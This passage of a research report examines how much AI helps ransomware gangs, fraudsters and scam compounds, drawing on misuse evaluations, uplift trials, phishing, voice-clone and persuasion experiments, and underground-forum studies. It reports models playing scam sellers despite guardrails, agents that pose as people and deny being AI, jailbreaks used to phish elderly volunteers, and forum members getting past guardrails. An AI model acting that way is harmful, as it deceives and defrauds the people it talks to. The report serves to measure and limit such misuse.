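A recurring question in the language model's answers was whether technical skill or organisation is the main limit on the number of ransomware gangs. If skill is the limit, AI should help groups with people and money but without expertise to enter ransomware, but few will enter if the limit is money, coordination, criminal contacts and willingness to take risks. The answers differed more from one another as the imagined AI became more capable.

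The human experts were similarly divided. Some thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware platform was getting accepted, and mentioned one that had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to do without a platform and use old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Critics replied that a gang needs a known name before victims will take its threats seriously.

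The entry fee can fall without help from AI. Police disrupted the platform that had asked for a bitcoin in 2024, and Europol reports that it offered its new version in 2025 for about $500. The platform had few victims after its return, which fits the view that reputation is harder to replace than money. Although an AI assistant can write a threatening letter for an unknown gang, it can't give the gang a record of carrying out its threats.

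For gangs that already have a name and a platform, AI could drastically shorten the work of finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, which the experts described as the most time-consuming part of an attack. Some of them doubted that gangs would use all the time saved to carry out more attacks, because more attacks attract more attention from the police. The experts also disagreed about which gangs would improve most. AI might help the weaker ones catch up, but those gangs may carry out fewer attacks, so even a large improvement might add little to total losses.

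This evidence suggests that AI increases the output of existing ransomware gangs more than it increases the number of gangs. The argument is weaker for ordinary scams, because a fraudster doesn't need a fearsome reputation and can start with much less money.

### Forecasts that nobody scores

Outsiders can check little in these forecasts because the NCSC uses classified intelligence and Europol describes its data as mainly qualitative. Neither publishes a count of AI-assisted crimes by type of offender or an estimate of how much criminals earn from AI. INTERPOL has tried to produce such an estimate for fraud.

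The agencies also rarely review their past predictions. The NCSC's 2025 update builds on the 2024 assessment without reporting which of the earlier ratings proved right. Those ratings would be difficult to score because "significant uplift" has no unit. A forecast that novices would carry out 20% of successful ransomware attacks by 2026, up from 10%, for example, would have been testable. Probabilities are easier to score, but only across many forecasts, because an event given a 30% chance should still happen about three times in ten, and a single unexpected outcome is little evidence that the forecast was wrong.

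Murray and colleagues publish their numbers, so critics can see exactly where they disagree. But no data yet link success on hacking tasks to success in real crimes, so a panel can agree and still be wrong. Individual estimates can also be wrong. One expert's figure for a quantity with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

Agencies may also tend to warn too much, since the public is more likely to blame them for failing to predict an attack than for predicting one that never happens.

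## Tests of what AI models tell would-be criminals

Researchers can also ask AI models for criminal help and grade the answers. These tests are easier to check than forecasts because anyone with access to the same model can repeat them.

The simplest tests count refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests when the model had no extra instructions, and to 99.53% in Anthropic's own chat app. These rates cover requests in 16 policy areas combined, so they don't show how the model handled fraud in particular. They also can't measure uplift, because an answer may give a criminal nothing that a web search wouldn't have turned up.

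### How the UK fraud study worked

In a February 2026 study, Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute graded how useful the answers were and varied the type of criminal, so their study is more direct evidence about who gains. The scenarios were romance scams, CEO fraud and identity theft, which means obtaining and using someone's personal data without permission. For each, they wrote requests suited to an individual without technical skills, an individual with such skills and an organised group.

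In each of the nine combinations, the researchers took a model through six stages of fraud, from planning to scaling up, with one request and one follow-up at each stage. One version of the requests stated a criminal purpose and another did not. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios and requests were realistic. This came to 20,088 evaluations across fourteen models, and the researchers ran each evaluation five times.

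Another language model graded the responses on two six-point scales. One, actionability, measures whether a response contains material a criminal could use directly. The other, information access, measures whether the response gathers information better than a web search would.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model refuses or gives no answer | The same |
| 2 | Only general advice | About what a basic search finds |
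| 3 | Tailored drafts that still need work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Material ready for immediate use | Detailed guidance, including how to fix problems |
| 5 | A tool that works under human oversight | New insights and details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that needs almost no human direction | Predictions of future developments |

The grading was reasonably reliable. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the grading model scored 0.72 with human experts on actionability, while the experts scored 0.85 with one another. On information access, the two scores were similar, at 0.79 for the model and 0.76 for the experts.

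### Guardrails mattered more than the type of criminal

Most responses would have been little use to a fraudster. On actionability, 88.5% scored two or below and 5.6% scored four or above. On information access, 67.5% scored two or below and 7.5% scored four or above. The remaining quarter scored three on information access, which means that they organised information better than a person could by hand. The most common real help was therefore saving research time.

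Two of the fourteen models were open-weight, and other developers had removed their guardrails. Of their responses, 22.5% scored four or above on actionability, four times the overall rate, but only 10.7% did so on information access. Removing the guardrails seems to have made the models much more likely to write usable material without giving them much more expertise. One of the two, small enough for a lone fraudster to run on an ordinary computer, had the highest average for actionability, 3.26 on requests that did not state a criminal purpose. The lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 1.45.

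The published numbers in UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* suggest that most of the high actionability scores came from unaltered models, although the institute's summary attributes them almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. The two altered models produced only about 6% of the responses, because several of the others ran at more than one setting. If the altered models scored four or above 22.5% of the time, they would account for roughly a quarter of the high scores. The other twelve models would then have scored that high about 4% of the time. Some of those twelve may have had weak guardrails to begin with, but a criminal did not need an altered model to get an occasional usable answer.

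Mai and colleagues then estimated how much each factor changed the scores. For each factor, the table gives the gap between the highest and lowest estimated effects. These gaps are differences in log-odds. The last column gives the corresponding odds ratio, which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the gap.

| What varied | Gap, actionability | Gap, information access | Ratio of odds, actionability |
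|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | 2.98 | About 124 |
| Whether the request stated a criminal purpose | 2.86 | 3.00 | About 17 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 1.01 | About 7 |
| Type of criminal | 0.35 | 0.19 | About 1.4 |

The odds of scoring above any given level were about 124 times as high with the most helpful model as with the least helpful. They were only 1.4 times as high for the type of criminal who got the most help as for the type who got the least.

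The models gave the most help with CEO fraud, followed by romance scams and then identity theft. The identity theft requests were more technical, and the models refused almost all of those that stated a criminal purpose. Requests that stated a criminal purpose for CEO fraud or romance scams got slightly more help, but the models still mostly refused or gave generic advice. The guardrails were therefore weakest for the frauds that depend most on manipulating people, which are easier to attempt without technical skills.

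### Similar answers can bring very different gains

Actor type had little effect, so the three kinds of criminal got similar answers from the models. They could still gain unequally from those answers. The study didn't measure gains, because the researchers wrote all the requests and no fraudster tried to use the answers. Suppose a model's advice raises the share of people who reply to a scam message from 1% to 1.2%. A lone fraudster who contacts 500 people gets one extra reply, while a scam compound that contacts 500,000 gets 1,000. The compound also has staff to answer those replies and accounts to receive the money.

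Beginners may gain more in relative terms, because they lack knowledge that an organised group may already have. A score of four on information access describes guidance of this kind, which people usually find only in specialised communities. But a draft that scores three on actionability still needs work, and an experienced fraudster is more likely to know what is wrong with it.

The study can't show which of these effects is larger because it had no comparison group working without AI. Instead, experts judged from experience what a web search would find. The study therefore lacks both numbers needed to calculate the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it.

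Some of the study's other limits probably make organised groups' gains look too small. The researchers fixed their requests in advance, whereas a real user would adapt to each answer, and an experienced criminal would probably do this better. The researchers also made only low-effort attempts to get past guardrails. A group can justify more work on this because it can use the result against thousands of victims or sell it to others.

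The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest ones all had guardrails. Larger and newer models were no more helpful, so the institute concluded that the risk depends on guardrails rather than capability. But a refusal scores one however capable the model is, so the scores don't show how much a strong model would help without guardrails. This matters most for groups, which are better able to run such a model.

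The study covered only text, so it left out deepfakes. It also left out document forgery, which Mai and colleagues note accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts, and money laundering, which the economic evidence suggests is the step that limits criminals most. *FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included both forgery and laundering. It found that small general-purpose open models refused nearly all plain requests, but its test set kept only requests that one model had already refused.

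### Models that do the fraudster's work

A fraudster may need labour more than advice. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play both seller and buyer in a common online scam, where the seller offers a "free" item, charges a delivery fee in advance and never sends it. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation where they were given that role, including closed models from leading American companies with their ordinary guardrails in place.

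Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. The example based on Herley's model assumed that AI would cut the cost of a wasted conversation from $20 to $1, and even $1 now looks high for a simple scam. However, these conversations were short. Those that ended in payment typically took three turns, while romance-baiting takes weeks.

At such prices even a lone fraudster can afford thousands of conversations, which removes much of a large group's advantage in labour. The group keeps its advantage in cashing out. Squire points out that a working scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

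The results also show that a count of refusals can be a misleading measure of safety. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of its 120 conversations, but in 88 it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing. Another model refused or warned the buyer in 13 conversations but took payment in 99. Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model. The seller's messages or reasoning identified a possible scam in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them.

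The payment rates are weak evidence of how real victims would behave. Squire instructed the buyers to want the item, and because each model played both seller and buyer, a high rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The next section covers experiments on people, which are better evidence.

Longer scams have proved harder for models to complete. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a December preprint by John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John D. Gallacher, who tested 19 models as agents in simulated romance scams. In 21 of the 190 runs (11%), all with open-source models, the agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer with payment details. Closed models did better here than in the delivery scam, perhaps because a romance scam is easier to recognise than a delivery charge, which sellers normally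 ask for.

### Novices and experts with and without AI

Trials that give AI to some people and not others come closest to measuring uplift, but very few involve fraud. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025) reports a trial in which 30 novices attempted a phishing task, some with an older AI model and the rest with only the internet. Everyone with AI completed the task, compared with 20% of the others, and AI cut the time needed by 57%. The trial included no experienced fraudsters, so it can't show whether novices gain more than experts.

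A larger trial did compare skill levels, though on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave AI to half of the 157 participants and set everyone three chains of tasks, each representing a whole attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast.

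This pattern fits the idea that AI narrows gaps in skill, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped them more by giving them basic skills and a reason to continue than by improving their work throughout. If the same is true of fraud, AI would increase the number of people who try it more than the number who become good at it. Guardrails also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did had to follow up at least three times.

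A hacking competition produced the opposite pattern. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that experienced teams using AI agents were much more productive than those without, while less-skilled teams did worse with agents than without them. The organiser, Hack The Box, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not, but it did not assign the agents at random, so the two sets of teams may have differed in other ways. Still, agents need someone to direct them and notice their mistakes, and a team of specialists resembles an organised crime group more than a lone beginner does.

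Biology trials show that a good answer from a model does not guarantee that a person will perform well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did better than an internet-only group on nearly all the computer-based tasks, but often did worse than the models alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives their accuracy as 4.16 times that of the internet-only group. It also lists a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, where AI did not significantly improve the main outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that those novices had eight weeks and models without the usual safety filters. Fraud needs no laboratory skills, but it also involves work outside the chat, such as opening accounts and handling money mules.

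Results for chatbots may be a poor guide to agents, which can carry out the work themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave its hacking challenges to agents publicly available as of April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Human participants given eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had mostly failed the harder challenges.

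When an agent does nearly all the work, the user's skill matters less, so novices get the larger relative gain. But the challenges used systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests against active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond, as a bank can freeze a suspicious payment.

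## Experiments on whether AI deceives people

A scam message earns money only if someone believes it, and only trials on people can show how often that happens. Researchers can't take participants' savings, so they count harmless acts instead, such as clicking a link, installing an app or giving away part of a small payment. A trial is better evidence about fraud when the act it measures is closer to losing money. The comparison group also matters, because an AI that outperforms beginners may add little to the work of an experienced team.

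### Which jobs in a scam compound are conversation

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting through interviews and an experiment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mainly from compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

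The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Workers message strangers in bulk and drop those who seem poor or wary | Low-level workers |
| Building trust | Workers chat with each target for weeks or months, in the role of a friend or lover | Low-level workers |
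| Taking the money | The victim invests through a fake platform, and invented fees and errors block withdrawals | Senior staff |

About 87% of the division's staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on the first two stages. The other 13% took the money and handled management, laundering and technical systems.

Most of the work in the first two stages consists of sending scripted text. Playbooks tell workers how to keep up a persona and answer objections, and one former worker described copying and pasting the dialogue. Language models can do this work, so Gressel and colleagues think those jobs could be automated. But the 87% figure covers jobs in one division and doesn't measure their share of its profits. If AI took over all 260 jobs, the division would still depend on the remaining 40 people to get money from victims who had come to trust the scammer.

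From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies. Fewer than 35% described pilots of more ambitious uses, such as one worker chatting with several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI agent that ran the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. That may no longer be true, because a short scam conversation cost about 1.5 cents in Squire's study.

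A scam compound that pays its workers little or nothing saves little by replacing them with AI. It can gain more by using AI to make them more productive. For example, a worker who can suddenly write fluent Portuguese can approach people the compound could not reach before.

AI gives a lone fraudster extra labour rather than replacing workers he already has. Other parts of the operation can be cheap too. One trafficking victim heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. But the lone fraudster would still have to do the senior staff's job himself, and launder the money or pay someone to do it.

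### Seven days with a person and an AI agent

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks to test whether AI could do the trust-building work. Thirty-two people started the main trial and 22 finished. Each of them texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the researchers told participants that both were people. The human partners worked at the university and had received six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

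On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI agent overall, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if they trusted both equally. The difference was clearest for emotional trust. On a separate scale of how reliable the partner seemed, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

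The difference in installations was only about six people. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI agent recommended a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners also lacked both the practice of a scammer who has done the job for months and the fear of punishment that drives many compound workers. Because the trial compares AI with beginners, it is better evidence of what a newcomer would gain from AI than of what a skilled scammer would.

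Installing an app resembles the step in these scams when the victim installs a fake investment platform. But installing a free app that is easy to delete is a much smaller decision than handing over savings. A large transfer gives the victim a strong reason to hesitate, and the victim's family or bank may step in. Gressel and colleagues caution that the 46% does not predict financial losses, and nobody knows what share of those ten people would have sent money. Because participants had to chat every day, the experiment also could not show how often targets would have stopped replying, which is a common way for scams to fail.

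In the compounds, workers build trust with people, then hand them over to senior staff. If 1,000 people are chatting with scammers and the trial's rates apply, human workers would hand over 180 of them and AI agents 460. If the senior staff can deal with only 200, AI adds just 20 victims, but it also lets the staff choose the 200 richest. A compound could also train more senior staff to deal with the rest. A lone fraudster would have to deal with everyone himself, so he couldn't use many of the extra people.

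Building the agent also took work, because an ordinary chatbot replies too quickly, writes too much and never starts a conversation. Some compounds employ software teams who could solve these problems, but a lone fraudster would have to buy a ready-made agent or build one with an AI coding tool. The models' guardrails were no obstacle to either. In a separate test, the researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the agent's instructions and then asked them in several ways whether they were AI, and none admitted it.

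When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Some had been suspicious during the week but had accepted an excuse.

### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. A phishing study can include more people than a study of week-long friendships, because researchers only have to count clicks. The results below come from *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) and a follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

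| Type of email | Clicks, 2023 | Clicks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

The trials used different emails, so the lower figure for experts in 2024 doesn't mean they had become worse. But AI and experts can still be compared within each trial. AI was well behind in 2023 and level a year later, when human help added only two points.

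Going by the 2024 result, someone who would otherwise have sent a generic email would get 4.5 times as many clicks with AI. An expert would get no more clicks per email but could save most of the writing time. We would expect this pattern if AI levels skill. However, the result probably overstates what AI adds for a patient amateur, because the AI emails were personalised and the generic ones were not. A fraudster could always research one target by hand, though AI makes it practical to research thousands.

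Using AI to write deceptive emails helps a state's spies less if they have a short list of targets and staff who already write convincing emails. A criminal group that needs many victims can replace more labour with AI.

For a later trial, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. They sent 268 emails in total, so about 4.5% of the emails led to a click.

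The trial shows that emails from ordinary commercial models can fool some older people, after researchers used prompts to get around the models' guardrails. It cannot measure uplift, because it included no emails written by people for comparison. The rate was much lower than in 2024, but this does not show that older people are harder to fool, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and at least one message was a simple offer of free coffee, personalized only with the recipient's name.

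After someone clicks, several more steps must also happen before they lose money. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Cloned voices

AI can also copy a particular person's voice from a recording. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners thought they were hearing one person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two real people who had similar voices.

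Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners were worse at telling clones from real voices, judging 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. A separate group of 50 was fooled less often by artificial voices that imitated no particular person, judging 41% of them to be human.

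*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest listening test so far, an online game with 1,768 players. It covered 138 systems for making or altering speech, not only voice clones. Players recognised 71% of fake clips, but only 61% of those from commercial services. They correctly identified 64% of real recordings, down from 73% in a similar test in 2021. People seem to have become more suspicious of all voices, including real ones.

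In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners correctly classified only 37.5% of short clips that imitated the start of a scam call. But the study had only 22 listeners and used two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general.

None of these tests reproduced a live call from someone the listener knew. A mother who has heard her son's voice for years might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss. But she might also miss it if she is frightened, the line is poor and she isn't expecting a fake. The tests can't show which effect is stronger.

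A skilled team can write a good email without AI, but it can't easily find somebody who sounds exactly like a company's finance director. Voice cloning therefore gives all three kinds of criminal an ability they mostly lacked. Barrington and colleagues note that one cloning service cost as little as $5 a month, which a lone fraudster can easily afford.

The amounts at stake are less equal. A lone fraudster who imitates a relative can take what one family can send. An organised group that knows who approves a company's payments and has accounts ready to receive a large transfer can use the same tool for CEO fraud. A state-linked group might use it to get an employee to grant access to a network.

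### Persuasion and real money

Experiments on persuasion are much larger than the romance-baiting trial, but they test something slightly different. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Scams use both, and these experiments can show how well AI moves people by argument but not how well it would sustain a false identity.

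*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people at changing strangers' views on British political issues. The strangers did not know whether their partner was human. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The last column divides the AI's effect by the human group's.

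| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 |

If AI took over the conversation, ordinary people would gain most and champion debaters least. Even the debaters would gain something, so organisations with skilled persuaders would also have a reason to use AI.

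Much of that advantage may disappear when the AI has to pass for a person. The models normally replied almost at once with about 300 words, while the debaters took around a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI agent that poses as a lover needs similar limits, because long, instant replies would give it away. Gressel and colleagues had their agent send short messages after delays for this reason. A fake investment adviser or bank help desk can keep the advantage, since customers already expect chatbots there.

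Under those limits, the AI was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. That would help a lone fraudster who is bad at conversation. The best talkers in a scam compound would gain little in any one chat, but software can run many slow conversations at once.

False claims did not seem to make the AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and that people were largely unable to tell them apart. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models were told to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for the theories,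 but a scammer would not give that instruction. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, so a developer's guardrails can still limit this kind of use.

In the experiment closest to fraud, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from a conversation with a professional canvasser. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of the difference came from larger gifts.

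The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, and they earned £140 an hour during the study. On these figures, a fraudulent fundraising operation that pays skilled staff could replace them with AI and collect more. But the researchers disabled copying and pasting, which workers in scam compounds rely on, so the experiment may understate what people can do with a good script.

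The sums were also tiny, and the money was a bonus participants had just received. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a larger stake. Most of its 572 participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity if they won, while the rest acted as human advisers. Advice from AI or from another person made no difference to the choices. The two results don't contradict each other, because advice is gentler than a fundraising appeal and participants knew whether they were talking to an AI. But an effect on £1 may not carry over to somebody's savings.

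Hackenburg and colleagues offered their donors a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect from the first conversation. That hardly matters to a fraudster who needs only one payment, though it matters more to a government that wants to change public opinion permanently.

Hidden persuasion looks even weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert method therefore offers little to a state that hopes to influence people through a chatbot it controls. Tadepalli (2026) argues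 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though any political campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

Romance-baiting falls between the two conditions. The scammer conceals the purpose for weeks, like the covert chatbot, but controls the conversation and eventually makes an open request. The policy experiment can't show whether weeks of affection make that request more effective. Its 21-point effect came from people whom the researchers had assigned to have the conversation, a limit that also matters for fraud. A lone fraudster with a very persuasive AI still has to find strangers who will talk to it, while a scam compound already contacts strangers in bulk.

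## What criminals say and sell on underground forums

Experiments can show that AI would make a scammer more persuasive, but not how many scammers use it or what they get out of it. Underground forums, websites where people swap advice about crime and advertise stolen data, tools and services, offer some evidence on both. Members often describe what worked, what failed and what they would pay for. But they also boast, repeat news stories and advertise things that don't exist.

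### The Cambridge study

The fullest study of AI on these forums is by Hughes and colleagues, who also applied the six stages of criminal growth to AI. They used a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database, which holds more than 100 million posts according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

The researchers searched for words such as "prompt" and "generative" and for the names of chatbots, then kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Many of these had little to do with AI, because search terms like "model" have other meanings. A program sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the 11 that concerned AI never had more than 100 new threads in a month. The real number was probably higher, because the program failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of threads on six AI boards that the researchers used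 as a check.

Thread counts are weak evidence of whether AI helped anyone, so two researchers also analysed about 3,200 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, while a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI. The model's picks were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues warn that they would have been wholly misleading on their own. Talk of coding with AI was rare, and the random threads showed that other uses were far more common. Collections of striking cases, including those that AI companies publish, all have the same problem.

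The researchers compared what they read with the two outcomes they had imagined: a disruptive one, in which software replaces a whole gang, and a mild one, in which AI mainly makes coding easier. Even the mild outcome might not make beginners much richer, because Hughes and colleagues expected it to produce a glut of poor services running on code their owners didn't understand.

### What forum members got out of AI

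The forums were closer to the mild scenario, and beginners gained even less from AI than that scenario suggests. Beginners don't need a model to write attack programs, because forum members already sell ready-made ones and give them away once they become less effective. People who tried to build their own with AI often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken, and experienced members mocked some of the results. Even when a model wrote code that a beginner could never have written, the beginner gained little, because they could have copied somebody else's.

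Beginners also come to the forums for company and status. Hughes and colleagues argue that people learn crime partly by joining a community they admire, which a chatbot can't offer.

Skilled members found AI more useful than less skilled members did, mainly for ordinary programming and often in legal jobs or hobbies. It saved them time looking up error messages, although they spent some of that time checking its work. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software flaw. The forums suggest that AI modestly amplifies existing coding skill. This evidence is fairly weak, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and those who gain most have a reason to keep quiet. The researchers respond that large gains would have produced a trade in guides and tools, which they looked for and didn't find.

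Forum members had more success with schemes that earn very little per attempt and are profitable only in bulk. They filled websites with AI-written text to earn advertising money, sold AI-written e-books, and ran social media bots. These often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. The University of Edinburgh reports that AI worked best for hiding the patterns defenders look for and for running bots that harass women or make money from fraud.

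Some romance fraudsters used AI to talk to more people at once, while others used generated pictures and voices to make fewer conversations more convincing. One member claimed to reply in a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, to make deepfake video calls. But members complained that people looking for affection online had started talking to chatbots instead, and that others had grown suspicious of anything automated. One seller of sexual chat was advised to stress that a real woman was involved and to charge more for it. Becker's argument about competition would imply that automated flattery earns less if everyone can produce it.

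Guardrails also held members back. After late 2024, members struggled to get around them, and most methods stopped working within a week. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but members found that the ones they could run were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails can work even when people get past them, because it is hard to expand a business that has to find a new method every few days. An organised group with technical staff could probably keep finding new methods more easily than a person working alone.

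The main sample ends before the strongest agents appeared, but Hughes and colleagues followed the forums until mid-2026. From January, coding with AI became normal there, as it did in the software industry. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get usable results, and people who announced finished AI-assisted products often complained later that they couldn't make money from them. Members who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative work. These posts are some evidence against a sudden change, though the agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges in April 2026 had been public for only a short time.

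The study also raises the possibility that AI will affect crime most through the job market. Forum members increasingly worried about losing legal programming work. If companies lay off many developers, some may turn to fraud, as Becker's model predicts when income from legal work falls. They would already have the skills that made AI useful to other members.

### Little talk of AI where the money moves

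*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of the stages of fraud. It covers nine communities on Dread, a forum that users reach through the anonymity network Tor. Of 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, 1,102 (0.30%) contained at least one of 32 AI-related terms.

| Subject of the community | Posts and comments that mention AI | Share of its content |
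|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud techniques and refund fraud | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen payment cards | 96 | 0.09% |
| Forged identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Bank fraud | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

AI came up in only 1% of the hacking discussion, so Sundriyal and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that AI saturates the communities where members build up knowledge. The difference between stages is clearer. People in the laundering community mentioned AI five times, compared with the roughly 117 mentions expected if they had discussed it as often as people in the hacking community. The first of the five came in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Laundering posts also drew more replies than any others, so members who wanted to move money were still asking one another for help.

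This fits the economic argument that AI does little to loosen the cash-out limit, but doesn't prove it. The list was mainly product names and technical terms, so it would have missed people who used AI without naming it. Launderers may also discuss their methods in private.

In the same data, few people work across the whole chain. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted about only one stage. Only 89 were active in all three later stages (forged identities, bank fraud and laundering) and at least one earlier stage. A lone fraudster who uses AI to write better messages would therefore still depend on other people for much of the work, unless AI also helped with the stages where these members hardly mention it.

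### Criminals who don't post in the open

Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge study. Organised groups need them less because they have their own staff and private channels, and people who work for a government have little reason to ask strangers for help. The study's finding that novices gain little is therefore much better supported than any conclusion about gangs or states.

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026), Dupont, Whelan and Paquette worked with a company that monitors criminal forums. They analysed 163 conversations from January to July 2025, with 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, some of which admit only people whom members have invited or vetted. Contributors were curious about AI but doubted that it worked well and worried that it might damage their business or expose them to the police. The researchers chose conversations about criminal uses of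 AI, so the sample can't show how common those uses are.

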